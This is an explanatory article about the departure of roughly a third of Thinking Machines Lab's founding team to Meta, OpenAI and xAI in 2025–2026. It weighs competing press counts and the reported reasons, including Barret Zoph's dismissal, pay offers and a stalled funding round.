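# The departure of nearly a third of Thinking Machines Lab's founding team

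## Thinking Machines Lab and the May 2026 report

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Mira Murati, formerly the chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched it in February 2025 with five cofounders, and most of its first employees had also worked at OpenAI. Business Insider reported in *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (13 May 2026) that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left, including three of the six cofounders. Seven of the 13 went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

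Business Insider based its count on LinkedIn profiles and conversations with four unnamed people. They attributed the departures to several factors, mainly very large pay offers from rivals and early staff having received their first shares. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment. Despite the departures, the company had over 150 staff in May, more than four times as many as at launch, according to a person familiar with it. Business Insider's figure for cofounders is already out of date, because Lilian Weng became the fourth cofounder to leave in late July, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

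"Founding team" here means the early staff listed under that name on the company's website. Business Insider counted 42 of them, but the company's launch announcement included only 29 people, so the website's list must include some who joined later. Only six people held the narrower title of "cofounder."

"Equity" means shares in the company, or options to buy shares, that employees get as part of their pay and come to own gradually. They can't turn it into money until somebody buys the shares, usually when the company is sold or listed on a stock market. At a young laboratory, equity may turn out to be worth a great deal or nothing. Fortune (2026) pointed out in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about listing within a year or two, which would pay out their staff far sooner than the newer laboratories probably could.

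### Murati and her cofounders

Murati comes from Albania and spent six years at OpenAI, which she joined when it was a small research lab. She helped launch its first product and eventually ran almost every part of the company, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). When OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it made her interim chief executive. She resigned in September 2024. Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left at the same time. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024) quoted Altman as saying that the three had decided independently.

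Within a month Murati was talking to investors. People close to her said at the time that there was no clear product yet. In *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile of the company for Contrary Research, Veeravalli (2026) says she concentrated on hiring researchers, especially from OpenAI. One former OpenAI employee said the new company appealed to people at OpenAI who liked doing research but were having to do product work.

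By January 2025 she had her five cofounders, every one of them a former OpenAI employee:

- John Schulman, the chief scientist, was a cofounder of OpenAI and one of the main minds behind ChatGPT. He had moved to Anthropic in 2024 and stayed there about five months.
- Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, had run post-training at OpenAI, the stage of development that teaches a model how to converse with people and follow their instructions. Before that he spent six years as a research scientist at Google, according to Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI*.
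- Lilian Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked there on robotics, applied research and safety, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS recounts in *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*. She was a vice president when she left in late 2024.
- Andrew Tulloch had been at Facebook for years and reached distinguished engineer, one of its highest technical grades. OpenAI tried to hire him in 2016, when he was earning $800,000 a year and OpenAI was offering recruits $175,000 plus a bonus of $125,000. He worried about the pay cut and did not come. He joined seven years later, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.
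- Luke Metz was a research scientist at OpenAI. Veeravalli describes him and Tulloch as senior technical staff who worked on the infrastructure for large training runs and on evaluation.

All three cofounders in Business Insider's count returned to former employers: Tulloch to Meta, which owns Facebook, and Zoph and Metz to OpenAI.

### A staff hired from rivals

Murati unveiled the company on 18 February 2025. The company said it aimed to make AI systems that people could better understand and adapt to their own needs, and it promised to publish much of its research and code. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, identified at least seven of the 29 announced employees as coming from OpenAI. Reuters' *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b* reported that nearly two-thirds of the launch team had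 worked there, which would be about 19 people, and Jin and Hagey put the number at more than 20. Others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, the chatbot company Character.AI and the French laboratory Mistral.

Thinking Machines Lab's website credits its team with work on ChatGPT, Character.ai, Mistral's models and PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models. Many of the researchers came from OpenAI's post-training team, which had built ChatGPT. Few people had that experience, and rivals knew that some of them worked at the lab.

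The company hired its first staff from other laboratories, and later lost some of them in much the same way. Murati herself was supposed to be part of the reason they stayed. Jin and Hagey report that she had earned the loyalty of OpenAI's researchers and engineers through emotional intelligence and a lack of ego, and that she set up a deliberately flat organisation in which even senior researchers carried the title "Member of Technical Staff".

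### Two billion dollars before a product

A seed round, the first substantial money a start-up raises from outside investors, is normally small, often a few million dollars. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab announced a seed round of about $2 billion, which Hinchliffe (2025) described as a record in *Mira Murati's record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*. The company was five months old and had no product or revenue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the trading firm Jane Street, Accel, Cisco and ServiceNow also invested.

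The investment valued Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion. Some accounts give $10 billion, but Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) specifies that this was the valuation before the new $2 billion investment (the "pre-money" valuation). On those numbers, the new investors bought about a sixth of the company.

The investors seem to have been buying only the people. Murati was so secretive about her plans that even some of her investors did not know what she was building, according to Jin and Hagey. In *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* (Garfinkle, 2025), Don Butler, managing director of the venture firm Thomvest Ventures, explained how an investor could justify such a deal. In the bad case, a giant such as Microsoft buys the company for a billion or two to get its staff, which is known as an acqui-hire. The investors get their money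 back through their liquidation preference, a right to be repaid ahead of other shareholders when a company is sold. In the good case, they own part of the next Meta or Google. Since the loss looks limited and the possible gain is enormous, the price can make sense even without a product.

The bad case only works for investors while the team is still there to be sold. If a large firm hires the researchers one at a time instead of buying the company, the money goes to the researchers, and the investors keep only their claim on the company's unspent cash. The good case also suffers if the people who leave would have built the product. Fortune notes that venture capitalists generally dislike seeing members of a founding team go. One former OpenAI researcher suggested to the magazine that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising by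 taking its prominent staff. That is an unnamed person's guess at Simo's motive, but losing prominent staff can hurt a company's fundraising.

The terms of the round also gave Murati unusual control. The Information reported in spring 2025, based on documents given to prospective investors, that her board vote would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. That would give her the final say on matters such as accepting an offer for the company or firing executives. The founders' shares would carry 100 times the votes of ordinary shares, according to the same reporting.

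### Tinker

The company released its first product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a bit further, usually on one's own data, so that it does a particular job better. It works on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the learned numbers (the "weights") that make the model run. The first models it offered included Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, as The Decoder reported in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker*.

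Fine-tuning a large model normally takes a cluster of expensive processors and people to keep it running. Jobs crash halfway, machines get out of sync, and a team may spend more time on the cluster than on the research. With Tinker, a researcher can write the training procedure in Python on a laptop, and the company's systems run it, assigning processors, saving progress and recovering from faults. Tinker keeps costs down by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so several customers can run their jobs on the same hardware.

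Tinker began as a free test version for invited users and was due to become a paid service within weeks, according to Crouse (*Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product*, 2025). The early users were mostly research groups. One at Stanford used it to raise a Llama model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%, Veeravalli reports, and a group at Princeton trained a model to prove mathematical theorems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was another early user. Since July 2026, customers have also been able to fine-tune Inkling, the company's own model (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

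Tinker was a specialised product, but it had users, and it came out less than eight months after the lab's launch. Joshua Gross, an engineer on the founding team who helped build Tinker from scratch, was at Meta by the following March.

### Meta's offer to buy the company

Meta's interest dated from the first half of 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was trying to catch up with the leading AI laboratories. Jin and Hagey report that he contacted Murati and offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab, but she refused. He then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees directly, in what Jin and Hagey call a "full-scale raid". His main target was Tulloch. Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, the new head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, messaged him repeatedly.

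Meta's recruiting effort failed at first. Tulloch turned the company down, and none of his colleagues had left either when Jin and Hagey published their article on 1 August 2025. Murati shared a flattering news report about the episode with her staff but told them there was no reason to gloat, because the good press was a distraction and the company had not built a product yet. Two people who saw the message described it to The Information.

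Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the description of Tulloch's pay offer "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said Meta was not interested in acquiring Thinking Machines. His statement does not rule out an approach some months earlier, and Business Insider, citing The Verge, reports that Meta considered a purchase in 2025. Meta probably made some kind of offer.

The purchase price is much less certain. The Next Web (2026) put it at roughly $1 billion. Jin and Hagey give no purchase price, and the billion dollars in their headline refers to Tulloch's pay package, so the two figures may have been confused. A $1 billion bid would also have been strangely low for a company whose investors were discussing a $10 billion valuation as early as that spring.

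In October 2025 Tulloch changed his mind and joined Meta. Thinking Machines Lab confirmed his exit to the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported. According to The Next Web, Meta then switched from trying to buy the company to recruiting its founding team one by one, and Gross was among the later hires. By Business Insider's count in May 2026, Meta had hired seven of the 42 members, more than OpenAI and xAI combined.

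## Who left, when, and what share of the team

Business Insider named four of the 13 people it counted (Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Gross) and gave only totals for the rest. Seven at Meta, five at OpenAI and one at xAI add up to 13, and 13 out of 42 is 31%, so "nearly a third" is right on those numbers. Other press reports name six more people whose destinations fit those totals. That leaves three people, all at Meta, whose names are unconfirmed.

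### How Business Insider counted

Business Insider's method seems to have been roughly to look up each of the 42 names on LinkedIn, where people post their own employment history, and see who now lists a different employer. Business Insider doesn't say how many of the departures its four unnamed sources confirmed.

This works well for someone who has started a new job and is happy to make it public. Gross's profile gave March 2026 as the start of his job at Meta, and the press reported it in April, according to Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*. The method works much less well for someone who leaves quietly. Some people have no profile, some update theirs months late, and a person who resigns without another job lined up has little reason to change it. The method should rarely count someone who hasn't left, because hardly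 anyone claims to work at Meta when they don't, so 13 is probably a minimum.

The destinations are another reason to think so. All 13 went to Meta, OpenAI or xAI. If nobody else left, then in fifteen months no one in a group of 42 went to Google DeepMind or Anthropic, returned to a university, started a company or took time off. That may be true, given how hard Meta and OpenAI were recruiting, but a search for new jobs at rival laboratories would miss anyone who left for other things.

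The figures also have less independent confirmation than the amount of coverage suggests. The American Bazaar took the May tally from Business Insider. In late April, the TechCrunch article *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain* also relied on Business Insider for its figure of seven founding members at Meta.

The count covers only the founding team. Business Insider mentions that Meta also hired a "star AI researcher" from the company who was not among the seven, but it gives no figure for how many later recruits had left.

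### The people who left

Tulloch left first. He told colleagues he was leaving on a Friday in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Infinity Compliance dates his move to Meta to August, but that must be wrong, because Jin and Hagey reported in early August that he had turned Meta down.

The next exits came three months later, all in one week. On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Murati told an all-staff meeting that she had fired Zoph. Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher on the founding team, resigned over Slack during the meeting. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* attributes this account to The Information. Simo announced the same day that OpenAI had hired all three, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).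 By Thursday, news had emerged that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, reported that Guy was going to OpenAI but did not say where O'Connell was going.

In February, OpenAI hired Jolene Parish, a cybersecurity specialist, and the press reported that two more members of the founding team, Gibson and Shpak, were moving to Meta. Gross started at Meta in March. Devendra Chaplot left for xAI the same month, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

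The table also includes Weng and a researcher called Rafael Rafailov, whose departures became public after May.

| Name | Date | Role at Thinking Machines Lab | First destination | Among Business Insider's 13? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulloch | October 2025 | Cofounder | Meta | Yes |
| Zoph | January 2026 | Cofounder, chief technology officer | OpenAI | Yes |
| Metz | January 2026 | Cofounder, researcher | OpenAI | Yes |
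| Schoenholz | January 2026 | Researcher | OpenAI | Probably |
| Guy | January 2026 | Researcher | OpenAI | Probably |
| O'Connell | January 2026 | Researcher | Unknown, but not OpenAI | Unclear |
| Parish | February 2026 | Cybersecurity specialist | OpenAI | Probably |
| Gibson | Reported February 2026 | Founding team member | Meta | Probably |
| Shpak | Reported February 2026 | Founding team member | Meta | Probably |
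| Gross | March 2026 | Engineer | Meta | Yes |
| Chaplot | March 2026 | Founding team member | xAI | Probably |
| Weng | July 2026 | Cofounder | OpenAI | No, she left later |
| Rafailov | 2026, announced in November | Researcher | Google DeepMind | No |

The "probably" entries are inferred from Business Insider's counts. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Guy and Parish match its count of five for OpenAI, and Chaplot matches its count of one for xAI. Guy's case is the weakest of the five because Kahn and Goldman call her a researcher but don't say she was on the founding team. If she wasn't, someone else would have to be the fifth.

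O'Connell is harder to place. The Decoder reports that four of the five people who left in that January week went to OpenAI. The other four names account for all of them, so he was not one of the four. If Business Insider's May count included him, he must be one of the three unnamed people at Meta, because the known names already fill the totals for OpenAI and xAI. He may equally have gone to another employer, or to none, in which case the count missed him. Or he may never have been on the founding list.

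Going by the reported dates, at least nine of the 13 left between January and March 2026, which is more than a fifth of the founding team. The others can't have left much later, because all five moves to OpenAI had happened by February, Chaplot had moved by March, and Business Insider put Meta's total at seven in April. All 13 had therefore left some weeks before the May article came out.

Like the three cofounders, Schoenholz and Gross were returning to former employers. Schoenholz had worked at OpenAI, and Gross at both OpenAI and Meta.

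By May, three of the six cofounders (50%) had left, compared with ten of the other 36 members of the founding team (28%). The gap could easily be chance, since a single exit among six cofounders moves their share by 17 percentage points. Still, "nearly a third" understates how much of the original leadership had left.

### 42 people or 29

All these percentages depend on who belongs to the founding team, which the company decided by listing its members. Goldman counted 29 employees announced at launch, so at least 13 of the 42 must have joined later. Jin and Hagey put the whole staff at roughly 50 in the summer of 2025, so the "founding team" seems to include most of the people hired in the company's first several months.

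Business Insider's own growth figures suggest that the company started with fewer than 42 people. Its source said that the headcount had "more than quadrupled to over 150" since launch. Four times 42 is 168, and a company with 168 staff would be unlikely to describe itself as having "over 150". The phrase best fits a start in the thirties, but it's loose enough to cover 29, which would mean growth of a little more than fivefold.

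The company had lost between 10% and 45% of the 29 people it launched with. Of the 13 people who left, the three cofounders were there at launch, but nothing published establishes that the other ten all were. The share is 10% if all ten joined later and 45% if none did. Narrowing the range would require a joining date for each person.

The better denominator is 42, because Business Insider took its leavers from the same list. However, the list is hard to check from outside, because the text of Thinking Machines Lab's home page included no staff names in July 2026. The team also included people who weren't researchers, such as Jonathan Lachman, a former head of special projects at OpenAI who was one of the 29 people at launch. If most of the leavers were researchers and engineers, as the known names suggest, the company lost more than 31% of its early technical staff, but calculating the exact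 share would require knowing everyone's job.

After 13 exits, 29 members of the founding team remained, coincidentally the same number announced at launch. By May, they made up about a fifth of the staff because the company had kept hiring.

### Nine leavers or thirteen

On 21 April, three weeks before the Business Insider article, The Next Web published a lower count of nine departing founding members, with five going to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Yet it drew the much more dramatic conclusion that Murati's company had "lost the majority of the team it was built around".

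Nine people are 21% of 42, or 31% of 29 if all nine were there at launch. The Next Web's claim of a majority was wrong on any reasonable reading, since nine is a majority only of a team of 17 or fewer. The claim may have referred to the leadership, but three of six cofounders is half, and Weng was still at the company in April.

The Next Web's count was also too low. It listed Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz at OpenAI but left out Parish, who had moved in February, and Guy, whose move was public in January. Adding those two gives Business Insider's count of five. The other difference is at Meta, where The Next Web had five people and Business Insider had seven. At least two of the four people added between the April count of nine and the May count of 13 had left long before, and probably all four had gone by late April, so the increase doesn't mean that four more people left in those three weeks.

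Infinity Compliance gives a third version, that Gross was the fifth founding member to leave the company. This can't be right, because Tulloch, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Parish had all left before him. He may have been the fifth to join Meta, as The Next Web presents him, and the claim was probably garbled in retelling.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "founder". *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* describes Meta as picking off the lab's "founders one by one". Of the seven people Meta had hired by then, only Tulloch was a cofounder, and the others were early employees.

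### Departures since May

Weng stepped down in late July 2026, citing her health, and within two days OpenAI confirmed she was rejoining the company, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) also reports both moves. Business Insider counted the cofounders as part of the founding team, so Weng's exit brings the departures to 14 of 42, exactly a third.

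Four of the six cofounders have left, and Schulman is the only one remaining of the five Murati recruited. The claim that the company has lost "the majority" of its cofounders has been true since July.

After leaving Thinking Machines Lab, seven of the 14 went first to Meta, six to OpenAI and one to xAI. The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* reports that Metz left OpenAI for Meta in August, so Meta has now employed eight of the 14.

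Rafailov said in November 2026 that he had left earlier in the year for Google DeepMind, which is not among the destinations in Business Insider's May tally. It isn't clear whether he was on the founding list of 42. If he was, the total is now 15 of 42, or 36%, whenever he left. In that case, Business Insider missed him if he had gone by May, but its count was correct when published if he left afterwards.

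The next table compares the counts. The last column gives the highest possible share of the 29, calculated as if everyone who left had been at the company at launch.

| Count | Leavers | Share of 42 | Highest possible share of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web, April 2026 | 9 | 21% | 31% |
| Business Insider, May 2026 | 13 | 31% | 45% |
| With Weng, July 2026 | 14 | 33% | 48% |
| With Rafailov, if he was on the list | 15 | 36% | 52% |

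If O'Connell was on the founding list and went somewhere other than Meta, the total would rise by one, to 15 without Rafailov or 16 with him. The company has therefore lost between 33% and 38% of its founding team, unless other departures went unreported.

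## The reasons given by the companies and by those who left

Reporters learned far more about the exits of January 2026 than about any others, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both gave their versions within hours and internal messages leaked. The companies disagree about why Barret Zoph lost his job as the lab's chief technology officer, but they mostly agree about the order of events. Zoph says he asked about returning to OpenAI roughly three months before Murati fired him.

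### The week of 14 January 2026

The most detailed account is The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*, which draws on unnamed people familiar with the events and on answers from Zoph. It traces the trouble between Murati and Zoph to the summer of 2025. In late July, when he returned from a break, she moved him into a more technical role with fewer management duties. In October, shortly after Tulloch left for Meta, Zoph contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI. By January, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had been unhappy with the company's direction for months. In the preceding weeks, they had been talking to OpenAI and Meta about joining one of them as a group.

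On Monday 12 January, Murati expected to meet Zoph alone, but Metz and Schoenholz were there too. The three told her that they disagreed with the direction of the company and were considering leaving. They asked her to put Zoph in charge of all technical decisions, on which she had the final say, and to have one of the company's most senior executives report to him instead of to her. Murati replied that Zoph was already chief technology officer and asked why he hadn't been doing his job for months. She also asked whether they had committed to jobs elsewhere. Metz and Schoenholz said they hadn't, and Zoph didn't answer.

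Only four people took part in that conversation, so the Journal's unnamed sources must be some of the four or people they talked to afterwards. Murati's side would be more likely than Zoph's to pass on her retort and his silence.

Zoph confirmed to the Journal that he had dinner with two Meta executives, Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman, on Tuesday, the day before he lost his job. He apparently hadn't ruled out Meta at that point.

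On Wednesday, Murati told the all-staff meeting that she had fired him. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz each posted in the company's Slack that they were quitting. The Decoder, summarising a report by The Information, says this surprised Murati. Both men had told her two days earlier that they might leave, so she can't have been wholly unprepared, but she may not have expected them to announce it in front of the whole staff.

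Murati soon posted on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch who had joined the company only in November, would be the new chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, Simo posted that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. She wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks". Zoph would report to her, and the other two to Zoph. By 5:32 that afternoon, San Francisco time, Bloomberg had published a story quoting both posts.

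The exits of Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were reported the next day. Alex Heath wrote on Thursday in Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* that more employees were in talks to join OpenAI and that at least a couple had already resigned after a "tense" all-staff meeting. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, an account apparently from the New York Times that Infinity Compliance republished, put the number at about nine more people, out of roughly 100 employees.

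That figure combines people who had left for OpenAI with people who only had an offer from it, and most of the nine don't seem to have been founding team members who moved there. By May, Business Insider counted five founding team members at OpenAI. Three of them were Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, so at most two of the nine could be the other founding team members there. The rest of the nine must have turned OpenAI down, joined Thinking Machines Lab too late to be on the founding list, or both.

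Heath compared the week to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned as chief executive. But Thinking Machines would have lost only about 12% of its staff to OpenAI that month, counting the first three, even if all nine had gone.

### Why Murati fired Zoph

The press has carried several explanations for the dismissal, some on the record and some from people whom nobody has named.

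| Explanation | Kind of evidence | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The company "parted ways" with Zoph | On the record: Murati's post on X | Bloomberg, The Wall Street Journal |
| Poor performance and speaking with competitors | One unnamed person, describing the all-staff meeting | The Information |
| "Unethical conduct" | One unnamed person, describing what Murati told staff | The Information |
| Several problems with performance, trust and conduct | Murati's internal message, which the Journal saw | The Wall Street Journal |
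| Misconduct, including sharing confidential information with competitors | Second-hand: Heath's summary of a Wired report | Sources |
| Zoph said he was considering leaving, and Murati fired him two days later | Memo from Simo to OpenAI staff | Kahn and Goldman, Sources |
| The company fired Zoph only after learning that he would leave | On the record: Zoph's statement | The Wall Street Journal |

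The first two unnamed sources seem to contradict each other about what Murati told her staff. This is probably because the internal message mentioned both performance and conduct, and each source may have passed on only one of them. The technology publication Core Memory also reported the words "unethical conduct", according to Kahn and Goldman. All of these reports describe what Murati told her employees, so they confirm that she made the accusation but are not independent evidence that it was true.

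The complaint about Zoph's performance is the most detailed. The Journal's unnamed sources said that executives noticed a decline in his work in the months after his change of role, and that his use of Slack fell steeply. Zoph told the Journal that technical managers often return to hands-on work to make sure they understand what is going on. He said he did so for two months, and that he also worked on recruiting and keeping staff, planning, and the release of Tinker. He was also out of the office for parts of November and December. Slack use is a weak measure of a chief technology officer's performance, and his absences would explain some of the drop.

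Wired's allegation that Zoph shared confidential information with a competitor is more serious than the claim that he talked to one about a job, and it has much less support. Zoph and Simo have both acknowledged the job talks, but nobody has published evidence that Zoph passed on anything confidential.

Zoph responded to all of these charges, telling the Journal that the company "terminated my employment only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and he called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". This is compatible with the Journal's account of Monday's meeting, because Murati could have complained about his productivity then and still have given him no such reason when she fired him on Wednesday.

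Simo's memo, which Bloomberg quoted and Heath saw himself, gives OpenAI's side. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She responded to the claim that he had been fired for "unethical reasons" by writing, "We do not share these concerns." She may have meant that OpenAI had looked into the allegations and found nothing, or only that the allegations didn't worry her. The published lines don't mention an investigation.

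Murati and Simo each had reasons to prefer their own version. Murati needed to reassure her investors and remaining staff, and firing a chief technology officer for poor work looks better than losing him to a competitor. Simo had just hired a man who would report directly to her, and she needed her own staff to accept him. The Journal's publisher, News Corp, also has an interest because it has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI, which the newspaper disclosed. The Journal still printed a good deal that was awkward for OpenAI's new recruit.

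The most reliable statements are those that went against the speakers' own interests. By saying "several weeks", Simo confirmed that Zoph had been negotiating with a competitor while he was still Murati's chief technology officer, which was one of the complaints against him. Zoph's own admission about October puts the first contact much earlier. On the other side, people close to Murati seem to have supplied much of the Journal's account of the Monday meeting, and it too reports that he talked about leaving before she fired him.

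Both explanations could therefore be partly true. Murati may have been unhappy with Zoph's work for months but acted only when she learned that he might leave. The dismissal set the date of his exit, but he would probably have left soon anyway. It explains even less about why Metz and Schoenholz left, since the reports contain no allegation against either of them and they had been discussing a joint move for weeks.

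The change of role in July may still have mattered. If it led Zoph to call Altman in October, then his falling-out with Murati was part of why he left, and perhaps part of why his two colleagues did. He didn't describe it that way to the Journal.

### Disagreement about the company's direction

The three researchers' own complaint to Murati was about how she ran the company. On Monday, they asked for Zoph to have the final say on technical matters. Their request closely fits Axios's report that top AI researchers say they care deeply about influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach.

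According to *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, the three had also urged Murati to strike a deal. Meta had discussed buying the company, and she had developed closer ties with the chief executive of Anthropic, but neither led to a deal. Heath's sources also said the 2025 talks with Zuckerberg didn't get far.

The reported terms of the 2025 funding round gave Murati the final say on any offer for the company. Colleagues who wanted a sale could try to persuade her, and leave if they failed. A sale would have turned their shares into money much sooner than a stock market listing would, so the disagreement about direction was partly about pay.

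One former OpenAI researcher, who was in contact with employees at Thinking Machines Lab, told Kahn and Goldman of "some frustrations about the lack of clarity" over products. The researcher said these problems had "been resolved more recently", but Heath's sources, who were close to the company, said in the same week that it still lacked a clear product or business strategy.

Heath also reported that the company hadn't been training its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which it could build products. Its only product at the time was Tinker. The Decoder reported that the company planned its own models and a consumer voice assistant for later in 2026.

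The release of Inkling in July suggests that the former researcher was at least partly right, since the company had probably decided to build its own model by January or soon after. But the three men may have known the plan and left because they disliked it.

Kahn and Goldman also noted that at OpenAI Zoph was to report to Simo, who ran products, rather than to Mark Chen, the head of research. They thought this might mean that the three wanted to do more product work and applied research than they could at Thinking Machines Lab. That's a reasonable guess, but Zoph's next job doesn't fit it especially well. In August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind to concentrate on reinforcement learning and post-training, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a method for training models, and post-training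 was his old field at OpenAI.

### The stalled funding round

In January the company was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, more than four times its $12 billion valuation the previous July. Heath's sources said it had been struggling to do so for a couple of months, and *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* also describes the effort as a struggle.

A stalled funding round can worry employees even if the company has plenty of cash. If investors balked at the higher figure, the staff's equity was worth less than they had hoped, while OpenAI and Meta were offering them a lot to leave. None of those who left has publicly given this as a reason, but it fits the reported complaints of the three researchers, who were pressing for a deal at about the time the round was in trouble.

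The departures also made an already difficult funding round harder. Several investors told The Information on the night of the announcement that it had caught them completely off guard, and The Decoder's summary of later reporting describes some of them as "rattled". The state of the fundraising in February or March therefore can't show what caused the exits in January.

An ordinary wish to recruit three experienced researchers is enough to explain OpenAI's hires. By his own account, Zoph made the first approach, in October, and he approached Altman, not Simo. The three were also talking to Meta, so they would probably have left even if OpenAI had shown no interest. The timing does make the former OpenAI researcher's guess that Simo wanted to disrupt the round somewhat plausible, since OpenAI's announcement came less than an hour after Murati's. OpenAI may well have enjoyed the damage to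 a competitor, but that doesn't mean it hired the researchers to cause it.

### Computing power and money

Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of computing power may also have led people to leave. Researchers need large numbers of specialised chips to test their ideas, and a young laboratory may have trouble getting as many as they would like. Meta, OpenAI and Google had spent billions on data centres, and the established laboratories buy so many chips that Nvidia treats them as priority customers. Google also designs its own chips.

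Kahn and Goldman also point out, however, that OpenAI has to use much of its computing power to serve its existing customers, and that its researchers often complain about what is left. A laboratory with hardly any customers can devote nearly all of its chips to research, so its staff might have more per person even if the total is far smaller. Thinking Machines Lab also had Nvidia as an investor. Kahn and Goldman present the shortage of computing power as their own analysis of young laboratories in general, and they don't quote anyone who left this one because of it. Axios does report that top researchers care about access to computing power when they choose an employer. The explanation is plausible for these departures, but nobody has confirmed it.

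The evidence that money was a reason is more direct. The former OpenAI researcher said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that some people were getting "insane packages" to return to OpenAI. In May, Business Insider's unnamed sources also put very large offers near the top of their list of reasons.

However, the former researcher is also the source for the frustration over products and for the theory about Simo's motives. Three of the explanations in Kahn and Goldman's article therefore depend on one person who, as described, worked at neither company at the time. Some of the other unnamed sources may also be the same people. The Information, the Journal, Heath and Business Insider were all reporting on a company of 100 to 150 people, and a few insiders could have supplied most of what they printed.

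Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that all the researchers with "sizable" offers from Meta turned them down the previous summer, which money alone also doesn't easily explain. Tulloch accepted a few months later, and others followed him. If money was the main reason, something must have made the same kind of offer more attractive in the meantime. The offers may have grown, or staff may have lost confidence in what their shares would be worth. The founding team also reached its first anniversary, when early employees typically come to own their first shares.

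### What the leavers said themselves

Apart from Zoph, the people who left have said little publicly about why, and most of what they and the company said was friendly.

When Tulloch left in October 2025, a company spokesperson said that he had "decided to pursue a different path for personal reasons" (Ha, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Andrew Tulloch heads to Meta*). The company also said it was "grateful" for what he had helped to build (Axios, 2025, *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders*). This explanation came from the company, not from Tulloch, and "personal reasons" could cover a family matter, a pay offer or a quarrel.

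Gross, the Tinker engineer, wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" at the company, according to The American Bazaar, which cites Business Insider. His post is weak evidence against the idea that everyone who left was miserable there. It doesn't count against the money explanation, because people can enjoy a job and still leave it for one that pays several times as much.

Friendly farewells are weak evidence in general, because people seldom criticise a former employer in public. Those who left Thinking Machines Lab had extra reasons to be polite. The leading AI laboratories hire from one small pool of people, so anyone who leaves may well work with the same colleagues again. Those who left with shares in the company would also lose money if they damaged it. Few people would announce on LinkedIn that they had moved for the pay, so it is unsurprising that the public statements hardly mention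 money and that the evidence about it comes from unnamed people.

Lilian Weng was much more candid when she announced on a Tuesday in July 2026 that she was stepping down. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than ever before, and that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She also described feeling guilty about taking sick leave while the company was rushing to release Inkling, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). Axios reports that being a cofounder strained her health and that she wanted a more focused position.

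On the Wednesday, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to help build better ones. (The headline of Constantin's article puts the two announcements two days apart, but the text puts them on consecutive days.) Companies rarely agree on a senior job overnight, so she had probably been talking to OpenAI before she posted her message.

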